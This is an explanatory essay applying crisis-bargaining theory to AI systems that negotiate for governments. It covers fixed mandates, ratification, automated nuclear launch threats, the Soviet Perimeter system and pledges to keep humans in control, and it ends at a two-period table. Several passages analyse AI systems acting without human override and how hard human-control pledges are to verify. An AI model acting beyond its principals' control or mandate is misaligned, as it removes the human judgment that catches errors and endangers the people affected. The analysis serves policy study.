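# Credible Commitment and Signaling When AI Agents Negotiate for States

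## Why states fight when they could settle, and what AI negotiators do

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states when either could use force instead. Much of it is talk, and a leader may threaten a war he would never fight or promise restraint he plans to abandon later. Research on crisis bargaining therefore focuses on credible commitment and signaling. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others expect its maker to carry out. Signaling is the attempt to convince an opponent of something it cannot see directly, usually the signaler's strength or readiness to fight.

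Diplomats have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. An AI negotiator is an AI system that drafts, delivers or makes offers on behalf of a state, with whatever authority the state gives it. As with a human ambassador, the government it works for is its principal, and the instructions and limits that government sets are its mandate. Whether such a system makes a state easier or harder to believe depends on why states disbelieve each other, which political scientists explain with a simple model.

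### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars recur even though both sides lose soldiers and money. When a war ends, the two sides hold some division of whatever they fought over, and both, including the winner, would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. No world government stops states from fighting, and leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than they lose. Fearon complained that these usual explanations don't show why the two sides could not find a deal that was better for both than fighting.

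To see that such a deal exists, let A and B dispute a prize worth 1, say a stretch of territory, and let x be the share that goes to A, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war gives A

p − cA

and gives B

1 − p − cB.

A prefers any share x above p − cA to war. B prefers to settle whenever 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, x < p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has width cA + cB, so it exists whenever war is costly to at least one side.

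If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. These add up to 0.75 because fighting destroys the other 0.25. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If the sides divide the territory according to the military odds and give A 0.6, A is better off than under war by 0.1 and B by 0.15.

Fearon defines the costs in this model relative to what a side could gain, so a state that cares little about the territory has a large c even if it expects few casualties. Resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs of fighting rather than concede. A resolute B therefore has a small cB and will concede less to A.

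The result rests on a few assumptions. One is that leaders do not seek risk, meaning they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks this plausible for nearly everyone who runs a state, with Hitler as a possible exception. If leaders dislike risk, the range of acceptable settlements gets wider. Another assumption is that the sides can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts to avoid a fight. Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes could logically cause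 war but doubts that they explain much.

The model also has a single true p, but the two states may estimate it differently. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts A's chance at 0.3. A still insists on at least 0.5, but B now concedes at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, so their mutual optimism leaves no share that both would accept. Fearon replies, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that two fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability, so if A and B disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner has objected that sports pundits share excellent information and still disagree about who will win. Fearon would not deny that generals do too, but he attributes such disagreement to limited rationality and asks what could still prevent a settlement between fully rational states.

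### How private information causes war

States can fail to settle because of private information, which is anything a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its opponent does not. This can happen even when both sides agree completely about who would win.

Suppose p is still 0.6 and cA is still 0.1, but B's cost is either 0.05 (a tough B) or 0.25 (a soft B), and only B knows which. In Fearon's model, A moves first with a demand, which B can accept or fight. The tough B accepts any demand up to 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the soft B accepts any demand up to 0.85. (At exactly those limits B is indifferent, and the model assumes it accepts.) A's best demand is therefore either 0.65 or 0.85. Both types accept 0.65, so asking for less gives up territory for no benefit. Any demand above 0.65 makes the tough B fight, so if A goes higher it might as well ask for 0.85, the most the soft B will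 accept. Above 0.85, both types fight.

| A's demand | Against a tough B (cB = 0.05) | Against a soft B (cB = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | B accepts: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 |
| 0.85 | War: A gets 0.50, B gets 0.35 | B accepts: A gets 0.85, B gets 0.15 |

Let t be the chance, as A sees it, that B is tough. The safe demand yields 0.65 for certain. The bold one yields 0.85 with probability 1 − t and 0.50 with probability t, so A gambles when

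0.85(1 − t) + 0.50t > 0.65,

which comes to t < 0.20/0.35, or 4/7. As long as A puts the chance of a tough B below about 57 percent, it demands 0.85 and accepts the risk of war.

War can occur here even though both sides are rational and neither makes a mistake. At t = 0.5, the bold demand is worth 0.675 to A on average and the safe one 0.65, so a rational A accepts an even chance of war for an expected gain of 0.025. In every case, including the one in which they fight, there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In general, A gambles when t is below the gap between B's two possible costs divided by the sum of B's higher cost and A's own. The probability of victory, p, does not affect this threshold, but A's own cost of war does. Raising cA from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 57 percent to about 36, which makes A less willing to gamble.

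This model explains how war becomes possible, but it is a poor tool for predicting any particular war. Erik Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in fighting and another did not comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads. The example supports his argument, since two crises with the same t and the same demand can end differently depending only on which B turned up. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately left out wars that leaders start because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considered such cases very important in practice.

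### Why B cannot simply say which type it is

A cannot find out whether B is tough by asking, because a soft B and a tough B would both say they are tough. In the table, a soft B ends up with 0.15 if A demands 0.85 and with 0.35 if A demands 0.65. If A would believe the claim, making it would gain a soft B 0.20, more than half of the most it can hope to keep.

Political scientists call such a message cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Fearon showed that when B's announcement has no effect on either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, provided A does not pick among demands at random, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. He allowed for exceptions. States that face each other repeatedly over similar matters may build a reputation worth protecting, and in some other kinds of bargaining cheap talk can help,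 for instance by showing that a side is ready to negotiate seriously. But in a one-off crisis over territory, the incentive to exaggerate makes the message uninformative.

Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would accept neither threats nor military action against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such a warning. Three days earlier, the German state secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

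States also hide information. In 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking London directly what Britain would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, saw the need for a stronger warning only around 29 July, when Austria and Germany could hardly back down. In 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. If the Russians had shared his estimate, they might have made real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. But Japan could not convince them just by saying that its army was good, because it would have said the same if its army were bad.

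### Promises, threats and signals that cost something

Bargaining can also fail when neither side has secrets. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some settlement to war and both know it, but one of them would later gain by breaking the settlement, and no authority above states can make it keep its word. The other side expects this and refuses the deal. Fearon attributes preventive wars to this problem: a declining state attacks a rising one because it cannot trust what the rising state will do once it is stronger.

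The economist Thomas Schelling, who treated most conflicts as bargaining, distinguished threats from promises in a way that helps separate the two failures. If A threatens B and B gives way, A has nothing left to do. A must fight or lose face only if B refuses. A successful promise, however, obliges A to deliver once B has done its part. B may therefore doubt whether A would really carry out a threat, or whether A will still want to keep a promise after getting what it came for. Most ultimatums contain both a threat and a promise. "Withdraw or we attack" implies that A won't attack if B withdraws, so it gives B no reason to withdraw if B expects an attack anyway.

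If words alone do not work, a state can send a costly signal. Fearon's 1995 article lists the common ones: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to go back on one's word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts such signals into two groups, and the field still uses his terms for them.

Tying hands means making a threat or promise credible by making it more damaging to break, or by removing the option of breaking it. Fearon's own example is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Opponents believe a sunk cost signal because it was expensive to send, and the sender can't recover the money whether it later fights or backs down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from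 signaling, which earlier work had often confused.

The example with the two Bs illustrates the difference. Suppose a soft B publicly vows to fight rather than let A have more than 0.65, and breaking the vow would lower its leader's payoff by 0.25. B's payoff from accepting a demand of 0.85 then falls from 0.15, the same as war, to −0.10, so B prefers war. A's best reply is to demand only 0.65, *even if A knows that B is soft*, because the vow has changed what B will do. The vow also makes the situation more dangerous. If A misses or doubts it and demands 0.85, B will fight, though it would have conceded before making the vow.

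A sunk cost does not change B's later choices, so it can only reveal whether B is tough or soft. The soft B would pay up to 0.20 to pass for tough, so a military parade that costs 0.10 does not show that B is tough. A display can separate the two types only if it costs less than the tough B would gain from being believed and more than the soft B would gain. No display can do that in this game, because the tough B gets 0.35 whether or not A believes it. A's safe demand leaves the tough B exactly what it could get by fighting, so it has no reason to spend anything on a display. This result depends on letting A dictate terms, but it shows that spending is not informative merely because it is wasteful.

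Real measures seldom fit only one category. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive afterwards. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled both effects together and found that bluffing becomes possible, which it is not in models with only one of them. Fearon also warned in the 1995 article that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it, because the most convincing thing a resolute state can do is take an action that might really start a war.

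### Five degrees of delegation

An AI system can play very different roles in negotiations between states, and loose talk about "AI diplomacy" tends to conflate them. It helps to distinguish five degrees of delegation.

1. A drafting aid writes or rewrites text when an official asks for it. The official decides what goes out, and the other side may never learn that a machine had a part in it.
2. An adviser recommends terms, predicts how the opponent will answer, or estimates how far the opponent would go. People still choose the offer.
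3. A messenger delivers its principal's words to the other side or to the public and has no power to change them.
4. A negotiator under a mandate makes and answers offers by itself, within limits that its principal has set. Nothing counts until the principal approves.
5. A negotiator whose signature binds can accept a deal on the spot, and its acceptance commits the state.

In the model, a drafting aid or an adviser affects A's choice of x and perhaps A's estimate of t, but gives B no new reason to believe A. A messenger is visible to B, but the messages it carries are no more credible than before. A negotiator with a mandate adds new private information, because B would benefit from knowing, for example, that A has told it to settle for anything above 0.5. Delegation itself could amount to tying hands only when the system can bind its principal.

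### Where practice stands in late 2026

Nearly all the uses of AI in negotiation that governments have disclosed are in drafting and advice. The clearest recent statement comes from Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation. He told journalists on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly" helps to prepare for negotiations, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He said that a user can load data into a model, ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He also said that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but that people must always check the output and that the human role is extremely important.

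Dmitriev's remarks may be weak evidence, since he was promoting Russian models at AI Journey, a technology conference in Moscow. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (2026), took him to mean the peace talks with Ukraine, though the words it quotes do not mention Ukraine, and noted that he did not name the models he uses. The Russian agency АПН, in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), wondered whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American one. Nothing he said shows how much machine-written text has reached negotiators on the other side.

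His account is still useful when read alongside the table above. Someone who asks a model for a draft that reflects their own position more fully is asking for a larger x. The model can write that draft and give good arguments for the larger share. But whether the larger share is wise depends on how likely the other side is to be tough, and asking for better wording provides no information about that.

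Other foreign services report similar uses. Slunkin, a former diplomat, writes in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that diplomats already use AI to draft bilateral agreements and test negotiating arguments, as well as for translation, meeting notes and studying counterparts' biographies. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in 2023 and found them "close enough to be scary" to what his department had sent him. Slunkin also proposes building systems that simulate a counterpart, or that have two AI agents play a negotiation against each other thousands of times. He expects negotiation to be the diplomatic function that is hardest for AI to take over entirely.

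Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a notice for a webcast with a technology vendor, reports that the US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in two years and spread its internal chatbot, StateChat, across the organization. Kruchoski (2026), in *Leading from the Edge*, describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built ten working tools, including chatbots on which officers can practise negotiating. One officer used three AI systems to analyze reactions to a major policy speech, digest cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, and got several days of work done in an afternoon. Those recommendations count as advice, whatever the officer then did with them. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's foreign ministry sets sights on digital ministry, diplomats* (2026) describes Vietnam's vaguer plans for "digital diplomats", who seem to be human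 officials with better technical training.

The quality of the advice varies. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, scores leading models on the advice they give about conflicts. In results published in August (IFIT 2026), ChatGPT scored 47 out of 100, Claude 42 and Grok 41.5, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral scored between 30 and 32. Five of the six had improved since the year before. IFIT cares about this because local peacemakers increasingly use such models as front-line advisers and are unlikely to have a foreign ministry to catch mistakes.

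AI systems also serve as messengers, in harmless roles. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson who reads out official statements on consular matters. Slunkin reports that the ministry did this partly to free human press officers for other work, including negotiating with foreign partners on media issues. Britain's Foreign Office uses a language model to draft replies to routine consular e-mails about lost passports or marriage documents, and an official approves or edits each reply before it goes out.

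No foreign ministry is publicly known to have let an AI system bargain with another state under a mandate, let alone bind its government. The closest case is Albania, which has given an AI character called Diella the title of minister. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported for the national broadcaster that Diella presented the country's new system of centralized public procurement on 17 November 2026. This role concerns domestic purchasing rather than treaties, and even there Diella has less authority than the title suggests. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that technology would support every step of the process while humans made the decisions.

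Treaty law supports the same conclusion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states act through "a person or persons" with authority to represent them. If someone without that authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Under that wording, an AI system's acceptance would need human confirmation. A government in a hurry could have a minister sign each agreement within a minute, without reading it, and the system would still formally be a negotiator under a mandate.

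## How giving up control can make a threat credible

Governments usually give their negotiators some room to concede, but in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a negotiator who has none may get a better deal. If the other side knows that the negotiator cannot concede, it has to choose between accepting the fixed demand and having no deal, and it will accept if it prefers the demand to no deal.

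Suppose again that war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so that both prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75. Two flexible negotiators might agree on the midpoint, 0.625. Now A sends an agent whose mandate forbids accepting less than 0.7, and B knows that nobody can change the mandate. B can keep 0.3 by agreeing or expect 0.25 by fighting, so it agrees. Because its agent could not accept less, A gets 0.075 more than it would have at the midpoint.

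Fixing a demand works only inside the bargaining range. An agent fixed at 0.8 would leave B with 0.2, and B would fight. A usually doesn't know where the range ends, so fixing a demand is the same kind of gamble as making the bold demand of a B that might be tough. The tough B, who concedes no more than 0.65, would refuse 0.7. A flexible agent could then lower its demand, but a fixed one cannot, and A ends up with the 0.5 it expects from war. B may also send a fixed agent, with a demand that clashes with A's.

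Schelling described two ways to make a threat credible by delegating it to an agent. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see, or it can hire someone who has their own reasons to be stubborn. His example of the second was a car insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver can because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. An AI negotiator has no career of its own to protect, so a government that wants to use one this way has to rely on the instructions it gives.

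### Why the other side must see the mandate

A has an incentive to say that its agent cannot concede even when it can. Suppose B cannot see the mandate and is deciding between two final offers, 0.7 and 0.55. The table shows what A gets.

| A's mandate | B offers 0.7 | B offers 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 (war) |
| Flexible | 0.70 | 0.55 |

B cannot see which mandate A has given its agent, so B's offer cannot depend on it. The flexible mandate is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better, and A should secretly give its agent some room and deny having done so. B can work this out, so it ignores A's claim of a fixed mandate and offers 0.55, which A accepts.

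The economist Michael Katz showed in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that in many games a contract between principal and agent has no value as a commitment if the other player cannot observe it. The exceptions depend on the principal's difficulty in controlling its agent. In *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied the same question for take-it-or-leave-it bargaining and distinguished between principals who instruct their delegates and those who give them incentives.

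B does not need to be certain, however. Let v be the chance, as B sees it, that the mandate really is fixed. Offering 0.7 leaves B with 0.3. Offering 0.55 leaves it with 0.45 if the agent has room and 0.25 if it doesn't. B gives way when

0.3 > 0.45(1 − v) + 0.25v,

which comes to v > 0.75. A claim that B finds merely plausible is not enough here.

### Why the government must be unable to change it

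Now suppose B can see the mandate perfectly, but A can still change it and lose k, say through embarrassment or delay. B makes a final offer of x, somewhere below 0.7. A can fight and get 0.5, or change the mandate, accept, and get x − k. A changes the mandate if x is more than 0.5 + k, so B need only offer slightly more than that. If k is 0.05, A gets about 0.55. A can be sure of the full 0.7 only if it would lose at least 0.2 by breaking the mandate. In this game, a fixed mandate is worth about as much to A as A would lose by abandoning it.

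For a human envoy, k can be large. Recalling an ambassador takes time, and the press reports it, which makes the government look weak. For an AI negotiator, k may be close to zero, because an official can rewrite its prompt (the written instructions a model receives before it starts work) between one message and the next, and B sees only the messages. Publishing the prompt wouldn't solve this, because A can retrain the model to behave differently under the same prompt. Retraining takes longer and uses computing power, but B can't see that either.

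A can also overrule the system without changing it. If every deal needs a minister's approval, the minister can approve a deal that the system rejected. Even if B is sure that the system will never accept less than 0.7, it might still hold out because it expects someone in A's capital to intervene. Or A can connect a different model to the same channel. Foreign diplomats might not notice a change of software, though they would notice a stranger claiming to be the ambassador.

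The secrecy hurts A even if A intends to stick to its mandate, since B cannot tell an honest A from one that has a second prompt ready. Poor control over the system would help A a little, because B would have more reason to take the model's refusals seriously if A's own engineers doubted that it would follow a new instruction. But A could still overrule or replace the model.

### The human version: ratification at home

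Human negotiators can show more convincingly that they cannot concede when they need somebody else's approval. Schelling gave the example of an American administration negotiating over tariffs or foreign aid. If the administration is free to make the best deal it can, its partners expect it to concede rather than let the talks fail. But if a law fixes its position and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the partners can see that the administration cannot concede.

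The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described international negotiation as two simultaneous games, one between the negotiators and one between each negotiator and the people at home who must ratify the result. He called the set of agreements that could win approval at home the win-set. A small win-set can help a negotiator, because she can say that she would accept the other side's proposal but could never get it through parliament. If A's parliament will reject anything under 0.7, B faces the same choice as it did with the fixed agent.

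Parliament meets both conditions fairly well. B can read the debates and count the votes, and A's government cannot give the opposition new instructions, as it could an AI agent. But governments exaggerate their troubles at home and sometimes persuade their legislatures to change their minds. The danger, as before, is that the win-set may be too small for any agreement to satisfy both countries. Putnam also pointed out that a negotiator may sign in good faith and then lose the vote.

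An AI negotiator could gain this kind of credibility from a statute. If the statute set the AI's minimum at 0.7 and required a new vote to lower it, B could believe the number. But a human envoy under the same statute would be just as believable, because B would be relying on the law.

### A machine that carries out the threat

A mandate restricts what an agent may accept. A machine that also carried out the threatened punishment could commit its government more strongly. The extreme case is a computer that can launch nuclear weapons.

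Nuclear threats are hard to make credible. A state that uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent can expect to suffer the same in return, so it has strong reason to back down at the last moment. Some scholars conclude that such threats work for little besides self-defense. They cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped in vain that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. Others reply that a state can make its threats more believable, for example by putting its forces on high alert or letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch. But even then a person must choose to fire and might hesitate, whereas a computer won't hesitate unless its programmers make it do so.

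In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether giving up control makes a threat more credible. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

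| | Study 1 (September 2023) | Study 2 (February 2024) | Study 3 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | about 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Versions each person read | one | one | both, in random order |
| Text gives a computer the final decision | yes | no | no |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no difference (about 39 percent for both) |
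| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | no significant difference | about 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no significant difference |

In Study 1, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others, but support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 percent. Study 2 omitted the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

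In theory, automation makes the threat more believable, and people who believe it become more willing to give way. Only Study 1, which had the most forceful wording, clearly shows both effects. The second group of citizens found the automated threat more believable but weren't clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they didn't find the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite as an excuse to voters. Either could be true, but the researchers proposed both after seeing the result. Each MP also read both versions, so they could see exactly what had changed. Earlier research supports this kind of design, but a nine-point difference in a small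 sample of 117 MPs is only suggestive.

The researchers had also expected automation to hurt the threatening state by making Russia look more dangerous and increasing British support for military spending and nuclear weapons. In Study 1 it did none of these things, possibly because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed such attitudes close to their limit. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compared the automated threat with an ambiguous one that did not openly mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that milder threat, the automated threat did produce all three reactions among the public.

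### What carries over to negotiation

Both versions of the story told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was on, so respondents did not have to wonder whether he was bluffing about the machine. In reality, convincing an enemy that the system is real and switched on would be the hard part. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if claims of automation bring leverage, states have a reason to make false ones. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim would be more believable if spies confirmed it, if the leader had publicly staked his reputation on it, or if the state was losing a war and had little left to lose.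 A claim might also be more believable if it came from a dictator known to distrust his own generals.

They also argue that a claim of automation can work even if the other side is not certain it is true. The earlier calculation shows when this is plausible. B gave way to the fixed agent only if it was more than 75 percent sure of the mandate, because war was only slightly worse for B than the concession. If war were worth −1 to B instead of 0.25, B would give way to the same demand once it was just over 10 percent sure. A doomsday machine may therefore frighten people a good deal even if they doubt it is real, but a mandate in talks about fishing rights would have little effect if the other side doubted it.

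A government can also reverse its AI negotiator's refusal of an offer, but not a missile launch. If the negotiator turns down 0.55 on Monday, the government can accept it on Tuesday. A launch system may also act too fast for leaders to stop it, whereas negotiations usually last for weeks and give a government many chances to change its mind. Even if B knew the current mandate of A's AI negotiator perfectly, it wouldn't know whether A would later change that mandate.

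The experiments support Schelling's general idea that people may take a threat more seriously when no human has to carry it out, but they provide almost no evidence that an AI system that can only say no would get better terms.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also argued that a threat can be credible when the party making it gives up only some control. He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the other will not believe it, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never start a nuclear war on purpose may still be willing to run some risk of one, and its opponent may concede to end that risk.

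Suppose A wants B to concede a further 0.15 of the prize, and each side would lose 10 times the value of the prize in a catastrophe. No sensible government would choose catastrophe to gain 0.15. But if A can ensure that a refusal by B creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, B's expected loss from refusing is 0.2 of the prize, so B does better to concede the 0.15.

A dangerous system can go off even if the other side obeys. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if B defies the threat, and *a* the chance if B obeys. B has a reason to obey only if 10(*r* − *a*) is more than 0.15, so a risk that B faces whether or not it obeys gives it no reason to concede. A bears that risk too. Once *a* reaches 1.5 percent, A's expected loss from a catastrophe cancels out its gain from a successful threat.

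The British citizens in Study 1 seem to have thought that automation would raise both kinds of risk. It increased their average estimate of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and of accidental use by over 13 points if NATO did not. On average, then, they thought crossing the line added about as much danger with automation as without it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents might still help the threatening state, because the target wants to avoid a disaster. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and let Putin switch the system off, but if he left it on, the target would still face the risk after conceding.

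Human judgment has stopped at least one such accident. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. An opponent who doubts a nuclear threat is counting on people like Petrov to hesitate. A government that automates its threat to remove that doubt also removes the person who might catch the next false alarm.

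### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest thing to a real doomsday machine is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The system may still be in use in some form.

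Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most accounts include communication rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to commanders. Perimeter did not involve AI in the modern sense.

Perimeter was much less automatic than its nickname suggests. In most accounts, a person in a bunker made the final decision. It also solved a different problem from the one in the Estonian scenario. Nobody doubted that Soviet leaders would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but an American first strike might have killed them before they could give the order. Perimeter preserved the ability to retaliate, and it could do that in secret. Moscow did not announce it to the Americans, so it cannot have done much to convince them of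 anything. A state using such a system to take territory would have to reveal it, because it would gain nothing if the other side didn't know the system existed.

The United States also prepared for the loss of its leaders by letting others decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority for various circumstances.

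### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022. China had long resisted making a public declaration, but in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make that decision (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI powered nukes*). In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

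The newest promise is broader and vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In the first, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a machine to start a minor operation without a human, and Bessent did not explain what counts as major.

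The Chinese account is more general still. In a report by the state news agency Xinhua, which Xiong (2026) republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report of his call does not mention military operations. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

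Russia, the country in the experiment, had made no pledge of this kind as of January 2026. That may have changed. Trump, Xi and Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks after meeting in China on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

Checking any of these promises would be very difficult. Schwartz and Horowitz favor a binding treaty against automated launch, written into each country's own law, but they concede that verifying compliance might be impossible. Compliance is hard to verify for the same reason that automated threats are hard to prove. Inspectors could visit a command post and find an officer at the console without learning whether the software can launch without him. Even if it can't, giving him thirty seconds to approve what the screen recommends would satisfy a rule that a human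 must be "involved", though people who trust a computer too much tend not to look for its mistakes.

A public promise still has some value, because a state faces consequences if it is caught breaking it. Horowitz places more weight on whether a state fears losing its ability to retaliate. A government that is confident it could retaliate after a surprise attack has little reason to let a machine launch for it, while one that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in the first hour might take the risk. On this view, the condition of a country's submarines and mobile missiles is a better guide to whether it will keep its promise than the wording is.

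Promises of human control also weaken a government's bargaining position, because they tell opponents that somebody can always overrule the machine. If Washington and Beijing believe each other's promises, neither can later claim convincingly that an automated system has left it no choice. A government that promised its parliament that a minister would decide on every offer its AI negotiator received would face the same problem, since the other side would know whom to press for a concession.

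## Promises of restraint when power is shifting

A fixed mandate or an automated threat can help a state convince its opponent that it will not back down. Sometimes a state instead has to convince its opponent that it won't exploit strength it is about to gain. Fearon blames preventive wars by declining states on the lack of a credible promise of this kind, a problem that can arise even if nobody's aims change. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

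### A war over two periods

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war today would settle who gets both, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting. A would win that war with probability 0.8. But B is growing fast, and if they fight tomorrow instead, A would win with probability 0.2. Both sides know all these numbers.

War today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. To keep the peace, B can offer A all of today's prize, worth 1. But tomorrow A could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so B can demand everything above that and A will give in. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so A attacks today.

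| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peace, with B demanding all it can tomorrow | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A binding split | 1.6 | 0.4 |

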